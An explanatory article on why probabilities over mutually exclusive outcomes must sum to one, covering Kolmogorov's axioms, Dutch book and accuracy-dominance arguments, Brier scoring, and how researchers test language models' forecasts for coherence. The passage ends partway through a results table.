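# Why outcome probabilities must sum to one, and how language models break the rule

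## Outcomes, probabilities and the meaning of coherence

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced them all. For a list of outcomes of which exactly one will happen, this means that none of the probabilities is negative and that they add up to one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give probabilities that don't add up to one when asked about each outcome separately.

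Suppose that exactly one of three candidates, Adams, Baker and Clark, will win an election. In three separate conversations, a user asks the same model how likely each candidate is to win. The model answers 0.5 for Adams, 0.4 for Baker and 0.3 for Clark, which sum to 1.2. Each number looks reasonable alone, but the probabilities must sum to one, so at least one answer is too high. A reader can tell this before the vote, without knowing anything about the candidates. The sum minus one, here 0.2, is called the sum deviation.

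### Events, partitions and the axioms

An event is something that either happens or doesn't, such as "Adams wins". In *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, Kolmogorov (1950) treated an event as a set of elementary outcomes. (The book is a translation of a 1933 German monograph, the source of the standard axioms.) Two tosses of a coin have four elementary outcomes: heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails. The event "both tosses come out the same" is the set containing heads-heads and tails-tails.

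Two events are mutually exclusive if they have no elementary outcome in common, so they cannot both happen. A list of events is exhaustive if at least one of them must happen. An exhaustive list of mutually exclusive events is a partition, and exactly one of its events will happen. The complement of an event is the event that it does not happen. In the three-way race, the complement of "Adams wins" is "Baker or Clark wins". An event and its complement always form a partition.

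Kolmogorov's axioms for a finite number of outcomes put three conditions on the numbers:

1. No event has a negative probability.
2. The event that contains every possible outcome has probability 1.
3. If A and B are mutually exclusive, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The rule for complements follows directly from the axioms. A and not-A are mutually exclusive, so by the third axiom P(A or not-A) = P(A) + P(not-A). Together they cover every possible outcome, so by the second axiom P(A or not-A) = 1. Therefore P(A) + P(not-A) = 1.

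For the election, we apply the same step twice. "Adams or Baker wins" excludes "Clark wins", so the probability that one of the three wins is P(Adams or Baker) + P(Clark). The first term splits into P(Adams) + P(Baker), which gives P(Adams) + P(Baker) + P(Clark). One of the three must win, so the total is 1. For a partition with more outcomes, we repeat the step more times.

Kolmogorov motivated the axioms by counting. If an experiment runs 100 times and two incompatible events occur 30 and 20 times, then one or the other occurred 50 times, so their shares of the runs add up too. An election can't be run 100 times, so a probability for a single election is more naturally a degree of confidence, one of the main concepts of probability that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes. Showing that degrees of confidence should obey the same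 axioms takes a separate argument. The best known is the Dutch book argument, which relies on bets that lose money whatever happens.

The axioms put few limits on the numbers. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three candidates satisfy them, and so do 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Which forecast is better depends on the candidates.

### When a sum other than one is no mistake

The rule holds for partitions, and a list of questions may not form one. For a roll of a fair die, the events "odd", "even" and "less than four" each have probability 1/2. Their sum of 1.5 is not an error, because the events overlap. A roll of one, for example, is both odd and less than four. To get the probability of "odd or less than four", we add the two probabilities and subtract the overlap, which gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/6, or 4/6.

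A sum below one may mean that the list of outcomes is incomplete. If a model gives the three candidates 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the missing 0.1 could belong to a fourth candidate. Kolmogorov said to include every variant that one regards in advance as possible, so an election list may need an entry for "someone else". An incomplete list can't explain a sum above one for mutually exclusive events, because the missing outcomes would need a negative probability to bring the total back to one. If the three probabilities summed to 1.2, giving a fourth candidate any positive probability would raise the total further.

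Rounding produces small deviations from one. The probabilities of three equally likely outcomes, each rounded to two decimals, sum to 0.99. This rounding moves each probability by at most 0.005, so it can explain a deviation of at most 0.015 across three outcomes. Models may round more coarsely than that. *Beyond Calibration*, a preprint by Li, He and Li (2026), reports an earlier benchmark's observation that the probabilities models write out tend to cluster on round values. A model that answers in steps of 0.1 could be off by 0.05 on each of three candidates, or 0.15 in total, which is still less than 0.2.

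Bookmakers deliberately set odds whose implied probabilities sum to more than one. Decimal odds of 3 return three times the stake, so a bettor breaks even in the long run by winning one bet in three, and the implied probability is 1/3. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) gives the example of a two-outcome match with odds of 3 and 1.4, which imply probabilities of 0.33 and 0.71, or about 1.05 in total. *Evaluating betting odds and free coupons using desirability* (2019) gives a three-outcome example with fractional odds of 3/4, 13/5 and 16/5. Fractional odds of a/b imply a probability of b/(a + b), so the implied probabilities are 4/7, 5/18 and 5/21, which sum to about 1.09.

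The excess is the bookmaker's profit margin, or overround. The odds are prices that include this margin, so it has to be removed before they can be read as the bookmaker's opinion. The simplest conversion, one of several in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026), divides each implied probability by the sum. The three outcomes then get 0.53, 0.26 and 0.22, which add up to 1.01 because of rounding. A language model's answer about Adams contains no profit margin, so a margin doesn't explain the 1.2 either.

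### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, call forecasts coherent if they are consistent with some probability distribution. For the three candidates, the coherent forecasts are the triples of non-negative numbers that sum to one, so (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) is incoherent. The definition also covers questions that do not form a partition. A model that gives "Adams wins" 0.5 and "Adams or Baker wins" 0.4 is incoherent, since the second event includes the first. A single answer between 0 and 1 is always coherent. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding events to the list can raise their measure of incoherence but never lower it, so a finding of coherence applies only to the questions asked.

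Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many cases. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) illustrates this with a forecaster, who is well calibrated if 30 percent of the events given a probability of 30 percent occur, and likewise for other probabilities. Coherence, by contrast, concerns whether forecasts are consistent with each other.

A forecaster who gives every candidate in every three-way race a probability of 1/3 is coherent. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, because exactly one candidate in three wins. But the forecasts give no information about which candidate will win. Dawid made the same point about a weather forecaster who always quotes the long-term frequency of rain.

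Calibration can hold without coherence, too. Take 300 days on which someone asks a forecaster separately for the probability of rain and the probability of a dry day:

| Days | Probability of rain | Probability of a dry day | Sum | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 80 |

The event happened on 180 of the 300 occasions when the forecaster said 0.6 (100 in the first row and 80 in the third), which is 60 percent, and on 120 of the 300 occasions when the forecaster said 0.4, which is 40 percent. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated even though the pair of forecasts is incoherent on two days out of three, because calibration averages over cases and the errors cancel.

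Coherence and calibration are connected. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who makes daily forecasts and learns the results along the way must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, though that certainty may be misplaced. Anyone who acts on a single case needs coherence in that case. Li and colleagues give the example of a system that puts the chance that a claim has support at 0.7 but, when asked about the same claim in the negative, puts the chance that it lacks support at 0.6. A program that acts on any probability above 0.5 will then take opposite actions depending on the phrasing of the question.

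Accuracy is how close a forecast is to what happened, and the usual measure is the Brier score. Brier (1950) proposed it for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is calculated by squaring the difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the outcome happened, 0 if not) for each outcome in a partition, adding up the squares, and averaging these sums over all occasions. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). In Brier's example, ten forecasts of rain or no rain score 0.19. It rained on three of the ten days, and a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.3 every day would have scored 0.42.

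Many later studies use a form of the Brier score for yes/no questions. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines it as the squared difference between one probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, averaged over all the forecasts. It runs from 0 to 1. For coherent forecasts of two outcomes it is exactly half of Brier's original score, so anyone comparing studies has to check which form each one uses. On the yes/no form, someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. *Calibeating: Beating Forecasters at Their Own Game* contrasts such a forecaster with a better one, in a place where rain falls every other day. Both are well calibrated, but the better forecaster says 100 percent before each wet day and 0 percent before each dry day, and so scores 0.

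In Brier's original form, the scores for the election depend on the winner as follows:

| Forecast for Adams, Baker, Clark | Adams wins | Baker wins | Clark wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (coherent) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1, 0, 0 (coherent) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 (incoherent) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

A forecaster who is certain that Adams will win is coherent, but gets the worst possible score if Baker wins. Andrews and Sarkar give the more extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 percent. This forecaster is coherent on any list of events. The incoherent model, meanwhile, scores better than the uninformative forecaster if Adams wins. Coherence alone therefore doesn't determine which of two forecasters came closer to the truth.

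### How a probability comes out of a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities sum to one by construction. The software picks a token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because of the random picks, the same question about an event's probability can produce the answer 0.5 one time and 0.45 another.

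The probability of a complete reply is the product of its next-token probabilities, as the glossary in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) explains. If "Baker" has probability 0.6 as the first token, and a full stop has probability 0.5 after it, then the probability that the reply begins with "Baker." is 0.3. These are probabilities of text, so to get a forecast about an election, a researcher has to choose a readout, which is a method of taking a probability from the model.

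The first-token readout measures a model's answer to a yes/no question from the probabilities for the first token of the reply, before the software picks one. Li and colleagues take the 100 most likely tokens and add up the probabilities of those that amount to "yes", ignoring capitals and spaces. They do the same for "no", then divide each sum by the total of the two. Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.50, "yes" 0.04, "No" 0.34 and "no" 0.02, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. All spellings of "yes" add up to 0.54 and those of "no" to 0.36, so the first-token probability of "yes" is 0.54/0.90, or 0.6. The division guarantees that "yes" and "no" sum to one within this question, but it doesn't constrain the answer to a second question that asks whether Adams will lose.

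With the other readout, the model writes its probability as a number, such as "0.6". This stated probability is generated text. The model may well have given the token "6" a probability of 0.3, but that 0.3 is not an estimate of Adams's chances. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) drew this distinction early, calling the stated number a "verbalized probability", and noted that the method applies to any model that produces natural language. The first-token readout needs access to the token probabilities.

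The two readouts can give different probabilities for the same model and question. Li and colleagues conclude that a language model has no single probability for an answer, so anyone making a claim about a model's coherence has to name the readout used.

### Why separate conversations need not agree

The design of a language model makes probabilities sum to one only across the possible next tokens after a particular text. "Will Adams win?" and "Will Baker win?" are different texts, so the model computes a separate distribution after each. No step in the computation compares the two results, and if the questions are asked in separate conversations, the text before the second answer doesn't include the first. The same trained parameters produce both answers, so the answers will usually be related, but that relation comes from what the model learned in training, and no rule of arithmetic enforces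 it.

Andrews and Sarkar use "coherence" to describe a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to anything one could call its beliefs. If a model read each answer from a single internal table of chances for Adams, Baker and Clark, the answers would agree except for noise in the reading.

When all three candidates are in one conversation, the model can follow "Adams 0.5, Baker 0.4" with "Clark 0.1" because the first two numbers are already in the text, but it may still give a different number. In a multiple-choice question with a first-token readout, the researcher divides each option's probability by the total for all three, so the results sum to one even if the model's answers to separate questions would not.

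Some products that return probabilities instead of text have the same problem. TypeSafe, which develops one such model, Jev, warns that answers to separately asked questions may not satisfy the identities of probability theory. Andrews and Sarkar asked each of their questions in an independent session because, in ordinary use, different questions come from different people, and the person who asks about Adams never sees what the model told someone else about Clark.

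## Why probabilities over exclusive outcomes must sum to one

Probabilism is the view that degrees of confidence should obey Kolmogorov's axioms, so the probabilities that Adams, Baker and Clark will win must add up to one. One argument for it is that someone whose probabilities are incoherent, meaning that they break the axioms, can be certain to lose money on a set of bets. Another is that, for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast would have scored better for accuracy whoever won.

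### Bets that lose whoever wins

The betting argument goes back to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" (1926), which mentions it only in passing, and to Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 identified a person's degree of belief with a betting price. For example, a contract might pay 100 cents if Adams wins and nothing otherwise. On de Finetti's account, a forecaster who gives Adams a probability of 0.5 considers 50 cents its fair price and is willing to buy or sell it for that amount.

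Suppose the forecaster's prices are 50 cents for Adams, 40 for Baker and 30 for Clark. An opponent sells the forecaster one contract on each candidate and collects 120 cents. Exactly one candidate wins, so exactly one contract pays, and the opponent hands back 100 cents. The forecaster's gains and losses, in cents, are:

| Winner | Adams contract | Baker contract | Clark contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
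| Adams | +50 | −40 | −30 | −20 |
| Baker | −50 | +60 | −30 | −20 |
| Clark | −50 | −40 | +70 | −20 |

The forecaster loses 20 cents in every row, which is the sum deviation of 0.2 multiplied by the 100 cents that each contract pays.

If the probabilities sum to less than one, the opponent buys instead. With prices of 40, 30 and 10 cents, the opponent pays the forecaster 80 cents for the three contracts and receives 100 cents after the vote. The forecaster again loses 20 cents whoever wins.

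The opponent can safely sell all three contracts only because the candidates exclude one another. If two could win, the opponent might have to pay 200 cents. Buying all three is safe only because the list is exhaustive. If a fourth candidate won, all three contracts would be worthless.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a similar recipe for each axiom. Suppose a forecaster prices Adams at 50 cents, Baker at 40, and a contract on "Adams or Baker wins" at only 80. The opponent sells the forecaster the two separate contracts for 90 cents and buys the combined one for 80, which leaves the forecaster down 10 cents. The vote can't change this loss, because each side owes the other 100 cents if Adams or Baker wins, and neither owes anything if Clark wins.

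The Dutch book theorem covers all these cases. If a forecaster's betting prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees the forecaster a net loss. No single bet in the set looks bad to the forecaster, because each is at the forecaster's own price.

### Why coherent prices are safe

The theorem would be a poor reason to obey the axioms if people who obeyed them could also be guaranteed a loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices satisfy the axioms.

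At prices of 50, 30 and 20 cents, the opponent can buy or sell any number of contracts on each candidate but can't guarantee that the forecaster loses money. To prove this, we calculate the forecaster's total for each possible winner, then average the three totals with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each contract contributes zero to this average. The Adams contract, for example, gains 50 cents with weight 0.5 and loses 50 cents with weight 0.5. The average is therefore zero, so the three totals can't all be negative. The proof fails for prices of 50, 40 and 30 cents because the weights would add up to 1.2, and the weights in an average must add up to 1.

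This protection is limited to losses that the prices alone make certain. An opponent who knows that Adams has won can take money from anyone still selling Adams contracts for 50 cents, even if the prices are coherent. For this reason, some philosophers count a loss as "sure" only if it doesn't depend on contingent facts, such as who won. The restriction to finitely many bets also matters, because without it an opponent can guarantee a loss for forecasters who satisfy the basic axioms but violate some further principle.

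### From losing bets to faulty beliefs

An incoherent forecaster can avoid the loss by declining to bet, or may never meet an opponent clever enough to exploit the prices. An opponent could also take the wrong side and buy the three contracts for 120 cents instead of selling them, which would give the forecaster a sure gain of 20 cents. Alan Hájek called this a "Czech book" and observed that a parallel argument would seem to recommend incoherence.

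Hájek's own answer is to let forecasters accept bets that are fair or better than fair. A coherent forecaster with prices of 50, 30 and 20 cents would then also sell the three contracts at 50, 40 and 30 cents, and would make the same 20 cents. But this forecaster would refuse to buy the Baker and Clark contracts at those prices, and so would avoid the sure loss.

It still doesn't follow that the incoherent forecaster's beliefs are at fault. Many philosophers reply that the bets only illustrate an inconsistency that exists whether or not anyone bets. A set of three contracts, one on each candidate, always pays 100 cents, so a forecaster who values the set at 120 cents and a dollar bill at 100 cents has put two values on the same thing. Ramsey's essay supports this reading, since he complained that such a person's choice would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him".

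The reply works only if people's betting prices match their beliefs, and they don't always. A person may be 50 percent confident in a mathematical statement while knowing that 50 cents is not a fair price for a contract on it, because the statement is either provably true or provably false. People also refuse bets because the stakes are too large to risk or too small to bother with. A person can also be fairly confident of something without having any preference about how to act.

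In 1996 and 2004, David Christensen tried to loosen the link between belief and betting. He argued that a degree of belief "sanctions" certain bets as fair rather than causing anyone to bet, and that beliefs are defective if they sanction a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. His later version starts with imaginary agents who care only about money, then extends the conclusion to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these agents' defect comes from their beliefs combined with their love of money, so it doesn't carry over to people with other preferences.

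Brian Hedden found a more technical gap in 2013. Calling 50 cents a fair price for the Adams contract means that the expected gain is zero, and this calculation assumes that the probability of Adams losing is 1 − 0.5. For someone who gives "Adams wins" 0.5 and "Adams does not win" 0.7, the expected gain from buying at 50 cents is 0.5 × 50 − 0.7 × 50, or −10 cents, so the price is unfair by their own numbers. The step from beliefs to prices therefore assumes part of the rule for complements, which the argument was supposed to establish.

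Another objection is that a person may be willing to accept bets separately but not together. The forecaster agreed to each contract separately, and the loss appears only when all three are in force. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but not both, because losing both would mean walking home. Henry Kyburg raised this objection in 1978, and Frederic Schick made it prominent in 1986 with "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps", which challenges the assumption that the value of several bets together is the sum of their separate values.

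The usual response is to keep the stakes to a few cents, or to measure them in utility (how much a person values a result) instead of money. This makes it plausible that the value of a set of bets equals the sum of their individual values, but it doesn't prove that rationality requires this. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Armendt (1993) tried to state exactly what the argument presupposes, without claiming that everyone must accept its conclusion. He still found it more valuable than most of its critics do. The argument succeeds for a forecaster whose probabilities serve as prices for bets, and some researchers use the size of the guaranteed loss to measure incoherence. For beliefs that nobody uses to evaluate bets, the rule that probabilities sum to one needs a different justification.

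### A forecast that scores better whoever wins

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, proposed judging degrees of belief by how accurately they represent the world. He argued that a degree of belief can be more or less accurate, whereas a full belief is either right or wrong. On his account, accuracy rises with confidence in a truth and falls with confidence in a falsehood.

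He started from a game that de Finetti and Leonard Savage devised in the 1970s. A player receives a dollar for reporting numbers for several propositions, then repays part of it depending on how far the numbers were from the truth. The repayment is the average squared error. In Joyce's example, a player who reports 0.6 for a proposition and 0.2 for its negation repays 10 cents if the proposition is true and 50 cents if it is false. Reporting 0.7 and 0.3 would have reduced the repayment to 9 cents or 49 cents, saving the player a penny in either case.

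The same thing happens in the election. Take the incoherent forecast (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) and subtract a third of the sum deviation, about 0.067, from each number. The result is (0.433, 0.333, 0.233), which sums to one apart from rounding. With the squared errors added over the three candidates, as in Brier's original score, the penalties are:

| Winner | Penalty for (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) | Penalty for (0.433, 0.333, 0.233) | Difference |
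|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.5000 | 0.4867 | 0.0133 |
| Baker | 0.7000 | 0.6867 | 0.0133 |
| Clark | 0.9000 | 0.8867 | 0.0133 |

The coherent forecast dominates the incoherent one, meaning that its penalty is lower whatever happens. The reason is that the results always add up to one, since the winner counts as 1 and the losers as 0. The three errors (forecast minus result) therefore add up to 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, whoever wins. If we subtract an amount a from each forecast, each error falls by a, and the sum of the squared errors changes by

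−2a × 0.2 + 3a².

This is lowest at a = 0.2/3, where it equals −0.04/3, or about −0.0133. For n outcomes whose probabilities sum to 1 + d, the guaranteed improvement is d²/n, provided the subtraction leaves no probability negative.

The improvement is small. In the example, the penalty varies by as much as 0.4 depending on who wins, which is thirty times the gain from coherence. The improvement also shrinks quickly as the deviation falls, because it depends on the square of the deviation. A deviation of 0.05 over three outcomes costs 5 cents in the betting argument but changes the Brier score by less than 0.001. The argument is strong because the improvement is certain. The forecaster could have had it before the vote, without learning anything about the candidates.

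### The geometry behind both arguments

A forecast for three candidates is a point in three-dimensional space. The possible results are the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle with these corners. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner that represents the actual result.

The forecast (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) lies above the triangle, and the perpendicular from it meets the triangle at (0.433, 0.333, 0.233). The forecast, this meeting point and any corner form a right-angled triangle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to each corner is therefore greater from the forecast than from the meeting point by the squared length of the perpendicular, which is 3 × 0.067², or 0.0133. If a forecast is already on the triangle, no other point is nearer to all the corners, because moving within the triangle toward one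 corner means moving away from another.

When events don't form a partition, the set of coherent forecasts has different corners. Each possible state of the world gives a list of ones and zeros, and the coherent forecasts are all the weighted averages of those lists, a set called their convex hull. Take the die events "odd", "even" and "less than four". A roll of three gives (1, 0, 1) and a roll of four gives (0, 1, 0). The forecast (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is coherent because it is the average of the lists for all six rolls.

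De Finetti defined coherence using both bets and penalties. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains that the two definitions agree because each is equivalent to the forecast lying in the convex hull. The diagram also shows the losing bets. In the election example, the perpendicular points equally in all three directions, which corresponds to the opponent selling an equal number of contracts on each candidate.

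### Other ways of keeping score

So far the result depends on squaring the errors. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved it for a broad class of scores. Their theorem, which appeared in a journal in 2009, requires the score to be proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces x. Let s(1, x) be the penalty if the event happens and s(0, x) the penalty if it doesn't. The score is proper if the expected penalty,

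p × s(1, x) + (1 − p) × s(0, x),

has its unique minimum at x = p, for every p between 0 and 1. Honest forecasters then expect the best score. With squared errors, someone who believes 0.6 and announces 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24, while announcing 0.65 raises this to 0.2425. With absolute errors, the same exaggeration lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so that score isn't proper.

The theorem has three further conditions. There are finitely many events, the score changes continuously with the forecast, and the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate events. Under these conditions:

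1. If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every possible case.
2. If a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast does strictly better in every possible case.

The proof follows the geometric argument, but replaces squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a generalized distance that each proper score defines. An inequality replaces Pythagoras's theorem, so the nearest coherent forecast lowers the penalty by at least its distance from the original. The case of infinitely many forecasts needs separate treatment, and *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) takes it up.

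Which coherent forecasts improve on an incoherent one can depend on the proper score used. The logarithmic score takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened to each candidate, a win or a loss, and adds these up. If Clark wins, the incoherent forecast (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) has a penalty of 2.41 and (0.433, 0.333, 0.233) has a slightly worse one of 2.43, so the second forecast no longer dominates the first as it did under the Brier score. However, the coherent forecast (0.427, 0.332, 0.241) beats the original on both scores whoever wins, so in this example a forecaster can improve on the original without choosing between the scores.

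The requirement that the scoring rule be proper needs justifying, because the result can fail without it. For example, if forecasts for three evenly matched candidates are scored by absolute error, the coherent forecast of 1/3 each has a penalty of 2/3 for the winner and 1/3 for each loser, or 1.33 in total. The incoherent forecast of zero for all three is wrong only about the winner, so its total penalty is only 1, whichever candidate wins.

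The standard reply is that absolute error rewards dishonesty, since someone who believes 1/3 can expect a better score by reporting zero. A critic can answer that the definition of a proper score weights the two results by p and 1 − p, and so favours forecasters who already obey the rule for complements. Joyce objected that Roger Rosenkrantz's earlier accuracy argument, which relied on the Brier score, begged the question, so in 1998 he derived his own result from general conditions on any reasonable measure of accuracy. Philosophers have disputed those conditions too, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, most arguments of this type now assume properness instead.

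Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a different worry in 2012. Suppose the forecaster has excellent evidence that Adams's chance is exactly 0.5. Every coherent forecast that dominates (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) under the Brier score gives Adams less than 0.5, so adopting any of them contradicts the evidence. But the theorem shows only that the three numbers can't all be right, and doesn't require the forecaster to adopt one of those forecasts. If the evidence about Adams is good, the forecaster should look for the error in the numbers for Baker and Clark. The forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is coherent and fits the evidence, although it doesn't score better than the original for every outcome.

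### Cox's derivation

The physicist Richard Cox argued for the rule another way in 1946, without bets or scores. He assumed that a single number measures how plausible a statement is on given evidence. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A. These assumptions, together with the rules of logic and some assumptions about smoothness, imply that the numbers follow the laws of probability after a suitable change of scale. Joseph Halpern showed in 1999 that, without further assumptions, the derivation can fail when there are only finitely many statements.

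Cox's result allows a change of scale, so it can't by itself prove that consistent plausibilities must sum to one. For example, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 sum to 1.2, but raising each to the power 1.2 gives 0.435, 0.333 and 0.236, which sum to almost exactly one. Someone who reported the original three numbers as plausibilities could therefore be consistent. Cox treated the choice of the ordinary scale, on which the numbers sum to one, as a convention. A forecaster who calls the numbers probabilities has adopted that convention, and anyone who uses them as betting prices or calculates averages from them relies on it.

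### Reasoners who miss logical relations

The betting and accuracy arguments both assume a list of possible cases, and a real reasoner may not know which cases are possible. Suppose someone who has never looked up the trillionth decimal digit of pi gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. These probabilities sum to one and seem sensible. But only one digit is mathematically possible in that position, so on the strictest reading, a forecast is coherent only if it gives that digit a probability of one. By that standard, full coherence would require everyone to know every mathematical truth.

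In "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967), Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard. He counted a case as possible for a person if the person doesn't know it to be false, even when a long enough calculation would rule it out. By this standard, the forecast for the digit of pi is acceptable. The election forecast of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 is still a mistake, because the forecaster knows that exactly one candidate will win. Following the sum rule takes much less logical insight than full coherence does, because one only has to recognize that the outcomes form a partition.

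Sometimes it takes a long proof to show that two descriptions exclude one another. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) addresses such cases with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day. The paper replaces the ban on Dutch books with a weaker requirement. Traders may bet against the algorithm's probabilities using any strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably fast, but none may make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

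The algorithm can therefore be incoherent on any given day, as long as no fast strategy can exploit its errors forever. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that its probabilities become coherent in the limit. They also considered an endless series of questions, each with the same number of alternative answers, of which exactly one is provably true. If a computer can generate the questions quickly, the algorithm's probabilities for each question's answers come to sum to approximately one, even if the proofs that exactly one answer is true take much longer to find. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that the sum rule is still a sensible target for a reasoner with limited time.

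### The value of getting closer

If full coherence can't be achieved, partial improvements aren't obviously worth anything. The dominance theorem compares an incoherent forecast with a coherent one, but it doesn't rank two incoherent forecasts. In many areas, a partial step toward an ideal makes things worse.

In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel argued that approximating coherence has the same kind of benefits as reaching it, if one measures the distance to coherence appropriately and reduces it in the right way. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which every incoherent set of probabilities has a unique nearest coherent set, so that the distance is well defined.

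In the election example, moving the forecast halfway to its nearest coherent neighbour changes it from (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) to (0.467, 0.367, 0.267) and lowers the sum from 1.2 to 1.1. An opponent who sells one contract on each candidate now makes 10 cents instead of 20. The Brier penalty falls by 0.01 whoever wins, which is three quarters of the reduction that the full correction guarantees.

Other ways of reducing the sum do not have this guarantee. If the forecaster cuts only the number for Adams, from 0.5 to 0.3, the forecast becomes coherent, but its Brier penalty rises from 0.50 to 0.74 if Adams wins. Dividing all three numbers by 1.2, which seems the natural correction, also raises the penalty slightly if Adams wins, from 0.500 to 0.514, though it lowers the penalty if Baker or Clark wins.

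## How a violation is tested for and measured

A coherence test compares a model's answers with one another, so researchers can run it without knowing how any event turns out. They choose events whose logical relations they know, ask the model about each event in a fresh conversation, extract a probability from each reply, and score the probabilities as a set.

### From events to numbers

Andrews and Sarkar built their events from a stock's return on the next trading day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation above and below it. Exactly one range will contain the return. Each range is an event, and so is each combination of two or three ranges, which makes 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 events.

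The model estimates the probability of each event in a separate conversation, and only the event changes between prompts. Each prompt contains the stock's last 60 daily returns, the four ranges, and a question about the probability that the next return "falls in" or "does not fall in" a given range. The model must reply with a single number to four decimal places, in a format that a program can read. If a reply contains no valid number, the program repeats the question.

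Andrews and Sarkar then score the 14 numbers together. Because the test doesn't require known outcomes, they could also apply it to returns on dates two, five and ten years in the future.

### Complements, partitions and unions

The smallest useful set of questions covers an event and its complement, such as "Adams wins" and "Adams does not win". Every yes/no question has a complement, so these pairs are easy to produce. But a model that answers 0.5 to everything passes every complement test, even though its answers for three candidates sum to 1.5.

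Asking a model for the probability of every outcome in a partition can reveal violations that checking each outcome against its complement misses. Suppose exactly one of three candidates, Adams, Baker and Clark, will win an election. A model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 of winning, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 of not winning. Each candidate's pair of probabilities sums to one, but the three probabilities of winning sum to 1.2.

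Another option is to compare the answer for a union, such as "Adams or Baker wins", with the sum of the answers for Adams and for Baker. This test works without a complete list of candidates, as long as Adams and Baker can't both win.

In an example from Andrews and Sarkar's data, a model put the probability of a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations at 0.4000, and of one between 0 and 1 at 0.3833. These sum to 0.7833, but the model answered 0.8167 for the combined range from −1 to 1. To four decimals, its three answers equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. This is consistent with the model counting days in the 60-day history and miscounting, but doesn't prove it.

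### The first tests on forecasts

Software engineers sometimes have to test programs whose correct output nobody knows. In metamorphic testing, they run the program on several related inputs and check that the outputs are related as they should be. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to AI systems whose individual answers people can't check, either because the system is better than any human or because the truth isn't known yet.

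Researchers tested chess engines, forecasts and legal decisions for consistency. Rotating or mirroring a chess position that has no pawns and no castling rights can't change who is winning. Yet for 20.2 percent of 200,000 such positions, the superhuman engine Leela Chess Zero gave the original and the changed version evaluations that differed by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but granted it to the same suspects when the researchers made their criminal records worse.

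One study ran four forecasting checks on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. It classed a violation as strong if its size was above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | Questions | Size of a violation | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | 175 pairs | Distance of the sum from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
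| Paraphrase | 104 questions, reworded three times each | Largest difference between answers | 30.8% | 12.5% |
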